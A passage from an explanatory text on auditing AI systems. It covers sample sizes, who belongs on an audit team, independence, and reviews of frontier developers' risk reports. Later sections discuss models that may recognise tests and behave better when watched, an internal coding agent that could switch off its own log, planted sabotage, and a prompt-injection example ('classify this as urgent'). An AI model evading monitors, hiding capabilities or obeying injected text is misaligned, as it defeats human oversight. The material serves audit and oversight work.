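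The researchers therefore calculated hourly pay both ways. They analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had obtained their own records from Uber under data protection law. After Uber introduced pricing that varied from trip to trip, average hourly pay was lower even by Uber's definition, and the company kept as much as half of the fare on some trips. The drivers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and comparing pay before and after the change can't rule out other causes. But an auditor who had spoken only to Uber might not have counted the waiting time.

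Suppose a nurse at the hospital mentions in an early interview that Sundays are chaotic. The auditor then examines Sundays separately and finds that nurses open only 45% of urgent messages within an hour, compared with 95% on other days. The overall figure of 90% had hidden the problem because only one urgent message in ten arrives on a Sunday.

The auditor can't tell from the log what causes the delay and interviews the Sunday staff to find out. They say that one nurse covers both the telephone and the queue, and that alerts for urgent messages sound at a desk nobody uses at weekends. The auditor should ask open questions about how Sundays work before presenting the 45% figure, because staff who hear it first may spend the interview defending themselves.

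### When the sources disagree

Suppose the employer with the résumé program requires a recruiter to review every rejection before it goes out. Managers tell the auditor that recruiters read each file and often overrule the program. The program recommended 6,000 rejections last quarter, but the override log contains only 12 reversals. Recruiters confirmed half of the rejections within four seconds of opening them.

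The managers may well be wrong, but there are other possible explanations, which the auditor can check:

- **The log may be incomplete.** The auditor reverses a test rejection and finds it in the log, so the log does record formal reversals.
- **The program may rarely make mistakes.** Two experienced recruiters from another office judge a random 200 of the 6,000 applications without seeing the program's recommendation. They would have interviewed 20 of these applicants, which suggests about 600 mistaken rejections in the quarter (95% confidence interval roughly 370 to 900).
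- **Recruiters may correct mistakes in another way.** In private, they explain that a formal reversal needs a manager's approval, so they add good candidates to the shortlist by hand. The auditor compares the shortlist with the program's recommendations and finds 140 such candidates.

Recruiters therefore rescued 152 applicants, many more than the log suggested. Even if every rescue was justified and the true number of mistaken rejections was as low as 370, recruiters corrected only about 41% of them. They also tell the auditor that they don't read the files anywhere else before confirming a rejection. The auditor can conclude that the employer has a rule on human review, that recruiters often don't follow it, and that most mistaken rejections still go out.

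An auditor who trusted the managers would have passed the employer, while one who trusted only the log would have reported that recruiters almost never correct the program. When sources disagree, the auditor should first check that they cover the same events and period, then consider how each could be wrong and look for evidence without those weaknesses. A second manager who repeats the first one's account adds little, because both may be describing the policy rather than what recruiters do.

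If the disagreement remains, the auditor should report both accounts and explain why the audit reached no conclusion on that criterion. Passing the employer by default would reward it for keeping poor records. The report should not identify the recruiters who described the workaround, since their managers might punish them for it.

### How many messages the auditor has to read

The blind review in that example worked with only 200 applications because mistakes were common. Showing that failures are rare takes a much larger sample. Suppose the hospital's auditor wants 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 2% of urgent messages. If it missed exactly 2%, the chance of finding no misses among *n* urgent messages would be 0.98ⁿ. The auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

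0.98¹⁴⁸ = 0.0503

0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.0493

The auditor therefore needs 149 urgent messages with no misses. If 4% of messages are urgent, the auditor would have to read about 149 ÷ 0.04 = 3,725 randomly chosen messages to find that many, or nearly two weeks of the hospital's traffic. Reading only the messages that the assistant marked urgent would be quicker but would reveal no misses, because a miss is an urgent message that the assistant did not mark.

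Good systems can easily fail this test. An assistant that misses 1% of urgent messages, half the rate the criterion allows, has only a 22% chance (0.99¹⁴⁹) of getting through 149 messages without a miss. The auditor can instead use a larger sample and allow a few misses, as the table shows.

| Urgent messages checked | Misses allowed | Random messages to read | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 2% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% |
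|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | About 3,725 | 5% | 22% |
| 236 | 1 | About 5,900 | 5% | 32% |
| 969 | 12 | About 24,225 | 5% | 82% |

All three plans protect patients about equally well from an assistant that misses 2% of urgent messages. The largest is much fairer to the supplier of a good assistant, but clinicians would have to read 12 weeks of messages. The smallest is reasonable if the auditor expects a miss rate far below 2%, since an assistant that missed one urgent message in a thousand would pass 86% of the time. The smallest plan would almost certainly catch an assistant that missed 7%. As with the criteria, the auditor should choose the sampling plan before seeing any results.

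Auditors of large platforms have used much smaller samples. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, examined how the first DSA audit reports described sampling. EY gave the example of checking 25 items out of more than 250, and extending the sample to at least 40 if one of the 25 had a problem. If all 25 are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 11%. In its audit of Snapchat, EY allowed an error of 5%. An auditor would need to check 59 items and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below that limit.

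A sample of 25 may be enough to check an automatic control that treats every case alike, or to add to other strong evidence, but it is too small to support a claim that people or an AI model rarely make mistakes. The other large firms disclosed less. KPMG used larger random samples when the risk was higher. Deloitte used statistical methods and auditors' judgement, but did not specify the statistical models or explain when it relied on judgement.

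A large sample can also come from the wrong place. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish between posts sampled before a platform moderates them and posts sampled afterwards, which exclude those the platform removed. If the hospital's auditor sampled from the nurses' queue, the sample would miss the messages with photographs that never reached the queue. The auditor should sample messages as they arrive at the website.

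Someone also has to decide which messages are urgent. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that at least two people classify each item, that auditors measure how often they agree, and that a panel of experts settle the differences. A high rate of agreement can be misleading when urgent messages are rare. Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 messages, each calls 40 urgent, and they agree on 950, or 95%. They disagree on the other 50, so only 15 messages are called urgent by both, and each clinician calls another 25 urgent that the other does not. The auditor needs clinicians who can agree on what "urgent" means before calculating a miss rate.

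## Who belongs on the audit team

Most AI audits need a team because hardly anyone has all the knowledge an audit can require. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) lists audit theory, knowledge of the auditee's industry, IT experience, deep technical knowledge of AI, and an understanding of ethics, culture, law and regulation. The hospital's auditor, for example, needs clinicians to judge which messages are urgent, but those clinicians may not know how to draw a random sample or check whether the translation company has deleted its files.

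### Working out the team from the criteria

A safer way to choose the team is to ask, for each criterion, who can judge the evidence, who can obtain it, and who could spot that the criterion is wrong. An auditor who starts from a standard list of professions instead might hire a lawyer the audit doesn't need and overlook the need for someone who reads Spanish. The table answers the three questions for the hospital.

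| Criterion | Who can judge the evidence | Who can obtain it | Who could spot that the criterion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant marks at least 98% of urgent messages urgent. | Two clinicians from another hospital | A data scientist, who can sample messages as they reach the website | An emergency nurse, who may object that "urgent" puts a possible stroke in the same class as a bad earache |
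| The share of urgent messages marked urgent is at most two points lower for Spanish than for English. | Clinicians who read Spanish | The same data scientist | A Spanish-speaking patient, who may know that people often mix both languages in one message |
| A nurse opens every routine message within a working day. | The lead auditor | The hospital's IT staff, who can export the queue's log | A nurse who works the queue, who may admit that people open messages without reading them |
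| The website explains the sorting before a patient can send a message. | Patients with different levels of reading skill | A social researcher, who can recruit and interview them | A blind patient, who may find that screen-reading software skips the notice |
| The translation company deletes every message within 24 hours. | A security specialist | A lawyer, who can negotiate access to the company's storage | The security specialist, who may point out that the company could train its software on the messages before deleting them |

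The last column is the easiest to neglect, because a team can finish an audit without it. Clinicians and data scientists could compare Spanish and English messages accurately and never learn that a third of the Spanish speakers mix the two languages when they write.

The team doesn't need a different person for every cell. A Spanish-speaking emergency nurse from another hospital could help with the first two rows. If the auditor can't find or afford someone to judge the evidence, the report should give no conclusion on that criterion.

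### What goes wrong when a role is missing

The main roles recur in many audits, though one person may hold several.

| Role | Main work | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Agrees the plan, reconciles the findings and answers for the conclusion | The tests show that the assistant works and the interviews show that patients wait for days, and nobody explains how both can be true. |
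| Data scientist or evaluator | Draws samples, runs tests and calculates uncertainty | The team reads only the messages marked urgent and finds no misses. |
| Domain specialist, here a clinician | Judges whether an output is right and how much an error matters | The team counts a missed stroke and a missed earache as equal errors. |
| Lawyer | Interprets legal duties and negotiates access | The team learns after testing that its contract forbids it to publish the results. |
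| Social researcher | Plans interviews and observation | Managers sit in on the interviews, and nurses describe the official policy. |
| Security specialist | Looks for ways to attack the system or steal its data | Nobody tries hiding an instruction in a message to move it up the queue. |
| Representative of affected people | Explains how the system reaches people and what a failure costs them | The team never hears about the patients who phone and now wait longer. |

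### Who takes part in published audits

Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model and recorded who played a significant part in each audit. Developers of the audited system did so in 46.6% of the documents, domain experts in 44.8% and end-users in 39.7%. Outside suppliers took part in 25.9%, usually to help with records rather than to lead. About two-thirds of the documents described several roles sharing the work, with an average of three auditor roles per document.

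Most of these documents are proposals, so the figures mainly show whom their authors would include. Fewer than half of the documents use the word "auditor", and those that do rarely state the auditor's position or qualifications. When several parties share an audit, the documents don't make clear who leads it or who is responsible for the outcome. In aerospace, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in the industry's quality standard.

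Unclear responsibility can let a basic mistake through even when everyone on the team is competent. Suppose the hospital's data scientist calculates a score of 98.4% from labels that two clinicians supplied, but the website had cut off the messages in the sample at 1,000 characters. Nobody catches this because the clinicians assume that the data scientist checked where the messages came from, and the data scientist assumes that the clinicians would have noticed if any were incomplete.

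### A radiologist and a data scientist

Sometimes two specialists need to look at the same evidence together. Davis and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on auditing AI that reads medical scans, in which Mahajan and colleagues call for a radiologist and a data scientist to "sit together for hours" and read every case where the AI failed.

Suppose the software missed 30 fractures. The radiologist sees that six of the patients needed surgery, while most of the others would have healed with rest. The data scientist notices that 18 of the scans came from one portable machine. If they work separately, the report will list severity and equipment as separate findings. Together they can check whether the six serious misses came from the portable machine, which would be a good reason to stop using the software with that machine immediately.

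The data scientist can also direct the radiologist to cases that look unremarkable. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, AI can make mistakes that a human clinician wouldn't, and many are not obvious. Unless somebody looks for them, they can go unnoticed until they harm a patient.

One specialist is better than none but may not be enough. For *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a radiologist read 100 chest X-ray reports written by an AI model and found some that put the problem on the wrong side of the body. This error is dangerous, yet it might barely change the score on a test that compares the wording of two reports, since only "left" and "right" differ. But no second radiologist read the reports, so the paper presents the types of error it identified as hypotheses to test.

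### One person who answers for the audit

Brundage and colleagues recommend that when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise, a lead auditor should hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report. Firms could also form a consortium. For example, a large accounting firm that knows how to run an audit and protect confidential records might bring in a small company that knows how to test AI models.

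The lead auditor also has to look for gaps between the specialists' work. Brundage and colleagues want the lead to see the results of any security assessment, even one the company arranged separately. At the hospital, a security firm might test whether outsiders can break into the website, while the evaluator tests whether the assistant labels honest messages correctly. Neither of them would learn whether a patient could get priority by adding "classify this as urgent" to a message.

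Independence rules can be stricter for the lead auditor than for the rest of the team. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. They also favour cooling-off periods for people who move between a company and its auditor. Experts are scarce, so if a long cooling-off period proved too restrictive, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor.

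A company could try to get around this by appointing a respectable lead who puts their name to work by a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest that leads sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better results in financial auditing. A signature is more useful if the lead can explain how the team reached each conclusion. For example, the hospital's lead auditor should be able to explain where the 1,000 urgent messages came from before signing the audit.

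### Internal and external teams

An internal team usually has better access. The hospital's own auditors could open the queue's log the same day, and they may already know that its clock runs an hour slow in summer. An external team might wait weeks for the log and then misread the times. But the internal team's employer controls its budget and promotions. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance.

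Outsiders can be lenient too. The best evidence comes from factories rather than AI. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. An outside firm carried out all of them, yet its auditors reported fewer violations when

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- someone on the team had audited that supplier before;
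- the team had less experience or training;
- everyone on the team was a man.

Short and colleagues compared existing audits and did not assign teams at random, so differences between the factories may explain part of this. They also counted the violations that auditors reported, not those that existed. Still, the result for returning auditors is a problem, because experience of a system is one of the main reasons to rehire someone. The hospital could instead ask last year's auditor to write a briefing for a new team, which would pass on that knowledge.

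Independent records may matter as much as independent people. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models audits of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the model, an internal team using the provider's logs reported 5.9% of the faults in the two classes it could see, and none in two other classes. An internal team that had the same managers, but a separate technical base and records that someone had vouched for, reported 51.6%. These figures depend on assumed values, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found, so they only illustrate how much the source of the records could matter.

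An audit can also divide the work between insiders and outsiders. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, split auditing into three steps that different bodies can carry out: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. They studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where failures could badly harm people outside the company, the risks were uncertain, or checking a company's claims was costly or involved sensitive information. Stein and colleagues did not measure which arrangement worked best.

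Under this division, the engineers who built the hospital's assistant can explain what a field in the log means, identify the version in use on a given day and help reproduce a failure. They should also be able to correct factual errors in the draft report. But they should not decide whether a message was urgent or whether a missed one counts as a failure, because they would be judging their own work. Davis and colleagues warn that in many of the audits they reviewed, the auditor effectively becomes the auditee.

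Specialists on an audit team should not check their own earlier work. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 radiologists checked software for detecting bleeding in the brain. None of them reviewed a scan that they had originally reported on, and each examined the scan before looking at the earlier report and the software's result. This helps keep radiologists from defending their own past mistakes. The audit was still internal, because the company that used the software carried it out under its own procedures.

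### How much affected people should decide

People affected by the system could advise the audit team, help set the criteria, or decide whether the system passes. Advice is the easiest of these for the auditor to arrange and to ignore.

People with local knowledge can notice things that specialists don't. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), educators in Hawaiʻi examined AI-generated pictures. One participant said an image was "definitely not a picture of a Hawaiian classroom", though somebody in Kansas might accept it as one.

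People affected by an AI system can also object to a definition that others take for granted. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer people examined four kinds of AI system, including software that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. For that software, the group thought it mattered most who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. An auditor who measured only how accurately the software applied the definition could give it a high score even if the definition treated an ordinary picture of a drag performer as explicit.

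A few people can help an auditor discover possible harms even if they cannot represent everybody affected. For example, a single patient can tell the hospital's auditor that people mix two languages, and the data scientist can then count how often they do. The workshop's participants all came from a single AI conference and had technical backgrounds, and each group had only 30 minutes for its analysis. These limits would be a serious flaw in a survey of how common a harm is, but they matter less for discovering possible harms. The auditor should consult more widely when setting a threshold, because that involves choosing how much risk other people should bear.

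Affected people may also lack technical skills. Birhane and colleagues found that auditors from civil society are typically good at communicating results but sometimes can't do complex quantitative analyses. That is a reason to pair them with an evaluator. *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites earlier research in which people without technical training led large investigations once they had tools to help them form hypotheses, collect evidence and report it.

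Patients are not neutral either. A patient who nearly died after a two-day wait may want the hospital to fail whatever the evidence shows, which is a reason not to let that patient judge the test results alone. Patients who still need treatment there may be afraid to criticise it, so it helps to include former patients or a patients' organisation and to keep individual comments confidential.

Finally, affected people may disagree. At the workshop, participants feared that a therapy chatbot for young queer people could repeat old prejudices about them, but accepted that it might do more good than harm for someone who could not safely see a supportive therapist. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* recommends giving community auditors a way to discuss conflicting judgements. If they still disagree, auditors should describe the disagreement in the report rather than average the judgements.

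Affected people should therefore do more than advise. At the hospital, they could help choose and rank the criteria before testing, and the lead auditor should publish a reason for rejecting any criterion they propose. They should also judge evidence that depends on their own experience, such as whether they can understand the website's notice. But like the hospital, they should not be able to overturn a measured result.

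### What auditors should disclose about themselves

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of background information to publish with an evaluation. Much of it concerns the auditors, who should describe their expertise, their experience with similar systems and any relevant training or accreditation. They should also describe whose perspectives the team represents and its social background, which they can do for the team as a whole to protect individuals' privacy. Other items cover how the company chose and paid the auditors, what their contract prevents them from saying and whether they have a financial interest in the result.

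The hospital's report might include this statement:

> The hospital chose the audit firm from three bidders and paid a fixed fee. The firm's data scientist, who worked for the assistant's supplier until last year, only extracted the logs. Two clinicians from another hospital judged the messages. The team included no patients.

A reader could then see that the former employee did not judge the results, and might reasonably doubt the conclusion about the website's notice.

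Few evaluation reports describe the evaluators in detail. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Twelve gave some information on the evaluators' expertise and three on their background. Only three gave details of how the organisation selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison, not the core team. Practitioners told the researchers that they mainly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work.

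Disclosure takes time, and outsiders may struggle to verify it. It also can't make up for a badly chosen team. If readers learn that the lead auditor owns shares in the supplier, they can distrust the report, but they still won't know whether the assistant is safe.

### Whether mixed teams find more

There is a good argument for including a nurse on the team that audits a hospital's AI system, even if a data scientist would find more faults. Suppose the system has 20 faults and one data scientist finds ten. A second data scientist also finds ten, but eight are the same, so together they find 12. A nurse finds only six, but five of those are new, so the first data scientist and the nurse together find 15.

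The evidence that this happens in AI audits is thin. Pranav and colleagues say they cannot show that their workshop found harms a technical audit would miss, because they did not compare it with an ordinary audit of the same systems. Short and colleagues found that all-male teams reported fewer violations, but they studied gender in factory audits, not a mixture of professions. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports an experiment with planted sabotage in which a human auditor paired with an AI one uncovered more than two humans did, but less than two reports from the strongest single AI model.

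Auditors could collect better evidence about who belongs on the team, with little extra work, by recording who first noticed each fault and whether anyone else found it independently. If the clinicians in 50 hospital audits rarely noticed faults that the data scientists had missed, auditors could spend the money for clinicians on larger samples instead.

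## Setting criteria for general-purpose models and their developers

The hospital's auditor could work out criteria from the assistant's intended use, but a general-purpose model has many uses. The same language model might sort patients' messages, interview applicants for the employer and write a student's code. Nobody, including the developer, can list everyone it affects or every way it could fail them. An error rate of 2% might be acceptable in the student's code but deadly when the model is sorting patients' messages.

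Developers also change these models often, so an auditor may finish testing a version that nobody uses any more. A company may also keep its most capable model to itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an unreleased system called Model 2, which was the company's most capable model in mid-July. An internal model has no customers to harm, but it can still create risks when it writes the company's software or helps to build later models. An audit timed for public release would come too late to address those risks.

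### Three ways to fix the scope

One solution, proposed in *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), is to audit governance, model and application separately. A governance audit examines how the developer is organised, such as who can stop a release. A model audit examines what the model can and can't do before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as the hospital's assistant, with criteria that fit that product. The results of one audit should inform the others. If the model audit finds that the model's Spanish is weak, for example, the hospital's auditor should test Spanish first.

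Auditors can also check the developer's own safety claims. In its August report, Anthropic supports its conclusion on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) with eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This approach gives auditors something definite to check, but it lets the developer choose the questions. However, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers AI companies' claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

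Brundage and colleagues would audit the whole organisation. They warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about everything around it. Their audit would cover digital systems, computing hardware, governance practices and models that the company uses only internally. The auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice.

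Suppose a developer's internal coding agent can switch off the log that records its work. Each approach could find or miss this fault.

| Scope | How the auditor could find the fault | How the auditor could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, model and application | An application audit covers the coding agent | Nobody thinks of an internal tool as an application |
| The developer's claims | The developer claims that its monitoring works | The developer makes claims only about the model's behaviour |
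| The whole organisation | The auditor reviews every internal use of AI | The auditor has too much to review and only reads the logging policy |

The whole-organisation scope is the safest for internal models because it does not depend on the developer mentioning them, but it is also the most expensive. Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to concentrate on particular areas, provided that the audits together cover everything. Somebody then has to keep track of which areas remain unaudited. Layers remain the better choice for the hospital, which can commission an audit of its assistant but can't inspect the developer's computing hardware.

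### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues replace the missing list of uses with four categories of risk. The criteria in the table are invented.

| Category | Example from Brundage and colleagues | A possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks | None of ten security specialists, given 40 hours each, gets the model to break into a test network. |
| Unintended behaviour | Harm to a user's property because the system pursues the wrong goal | In 1,000 coding tasks, the model never deletes a file that the user told it to keep. |
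| Information security | Theft of a model | No employee can copy the model's weights without a second person's approval. |
| Emergent social phenomena | Addiction to AI | Each month, a named committee reviews how many people use the model for more than four hours a day. |

The last criterion only requires somebody to look at a number, because people have not agreed how much use is too much. The others have thresholds, but an auditor would have trouble defending them, for example explaining why the threshold is ten specialists and not fifty. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on criteria detailed enough for these audits, and they call the standards for how companies and outside assessors should work together "nascent". The categories therefore help an auditor avoid missing a whole kind of risk, but the auditor still has to write the criteria.

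### Four levels of assurance

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These put more emphasis than the two levels in ISAE 3000 on how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues set as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks.

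At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to matter. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the model that the developer provides and accept that the developer has nothing more capable. An auditor at AAL-4 would have to establish that no more capable model was running on computers the developer hadn't mentioned. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but the proposal is already useful because a reader who sees "AAL-1" on a report knows that the auditor did not try to rule out such deception.

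### Scoring what developers promise

Auditors can also turn general principles of risk management into criteria for a developer's policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their AI.

The researchers began with a risk management scheme that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned it into 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each, producing 780 scores. For each score, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

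Some of the criteria build on each other. A company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It should then choose an indicator of danger and a matching indicator of protection. For example, using invented figures, a company might make a promise that an auditor could check: if its model can break into more than three of 20 test networks, its safeguards will stop at least 95% of attempts by hired attackers to misuse it. If the company can't reach 95%, it should pause development or deployment.

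Few of the promises were that specific. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
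| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Suppose there are two companies and two equally important criteria. One company scores 80% and 0%, and the other scores 0% and 60%. Their totals are 40% and 30%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would total 70%, which is the ceiling. The real ceiling of 54% is good evidence that companies could promise more than they do, because at least one competitor has already made each promise included in it.

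The overall ceiling equals the average of the four above it, which suggests that each dimension counts equally. Equal weighting is also a judgement, and a reader who thinks a well-run committee is worth little without a good way to measure danger would give analysis more weight, which would lower the overall ceiling.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

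Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did or how well they did it. A careful company with a thin policy would therefore score worse than a careless one with a good policy. They also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, whereas aviation had decades to develop its practices. Siméon Campos, a co-author, helped write the scheme they used as the standard, so the scores do not test whether it was the right standard.

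California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can hardly violate it by not pausing.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. Nathan Calvin later objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change might be justified, but an auditor who checked only the current version would not notice it. The audit report should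 name the framework version and list what has changed since the last one.

### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how its members use third-party assessments. It distinguishes three purposes:

- In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning.
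- In robustness assessments, they test the model with methods they choose themselves.
- In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise, for example by designing a biology test for its staff to use.

Supplementation can be valuable, but it isn't an audit, because the outsiders help with the developer's assessment instead of judging it. A developer that says it "worked with external experts" might mean any of the three.

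The forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous capability, and that models close to one might also benefit from robustness assessments. This would put scarce experts where the danger seems greatest. But the developer's own tests usually determine how close a model appears to be. If those tests underestimate the model, it will not get the more thorough review it needs. Repeating a badly designed test will not do much to reveal the error, though a good review of its methods might.

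The forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree most sharply over access. The forum thinks developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect things like training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want deep access, including to training processes, governance records and staff. The forum's caution is reasonable because giving more outsiders access to a model's weights creates more opportunities to steal them, but an auditor often can't know what is necessary before looking. The hospital's auditor discovered the missing photographs only because the auditor was collecting messages from the website. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, which would address much of the forum's concern.

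The forum acknowledges that confirmation is limited because documents describe how a safeguard should work, not how it performs under stress, and because a review applies to one point in time. It also acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing the capabilities of frontier models, which makes assessors' results hard to compare.

### What METR agreed to examine

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It mostly addressed the narrow question of whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning supported the company's conclusion about a particular risk.

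An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key staff.

In a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received an unredacted report. It agreed that the risk was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It based its conclusion partly on the model having been used for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence about everyday behaviour, but not much evidence about failures that are rare or that the model could hide.

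METR also warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might make the results of misalignment tests less reliable. Other models often suspect that they are being tested too, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not do so otherwise. Behavioural tests alone therefore can't support a confident conclusion that a model is safe.

Anthropic's report of February 2026 also covered the risk of a model automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its models had already reached the top of most of the tests. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had answered that the model could not do a researcher's job, up to 17% of its staff might have disagreed (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). METR also objected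 to how the survey framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That mistake barely changes the arithmetic, but an outside reviewer should catch such errors.

METR judged that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor who could only pass or fail the report would have had to leave out one of these two findings.

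### Low risk, inadequate evidence

A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion but find the support for it inadequate. The clearest example is from October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

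The two judgements are compatible because they answer different questions. Developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that their safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the first argument. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why that was enough:

risk = chance that the model is misaligned × chance that such a model is capable enough × chance that the safeguards then fail

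Suppose the evidence on misalignment is so poor that its probability could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and that the safeguards would fail half the time.

| Chance that the model is capable enough | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 8 |

In the first row, the auditor knows almost nothing about the model's aims but can still call the risk low. In the second, the auditor knows just as little and can no longer reach a useful conclusion. (Whether 1 in 4,000 is low enough for a catastrophe is a separate question.) "Risk is low" and "the developer has ruled out misalignment" should therefore be separate criteria. A developer that reports only that risk is low will seem to have ruled out misalignment when it has not yet needed to.

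Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. That report included examples that the public version left out, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

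### More access, less public evidence

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions.

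The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), drew on much more information, since Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The private version also showed how a true statement can mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could easily have taken that to mean a factor of 1.3. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

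On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on the progress it expected from future models rather than progress it had observed. The threshold allows for either, so an auditor who had checked only observed progress would have tested half of the criterion.

Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

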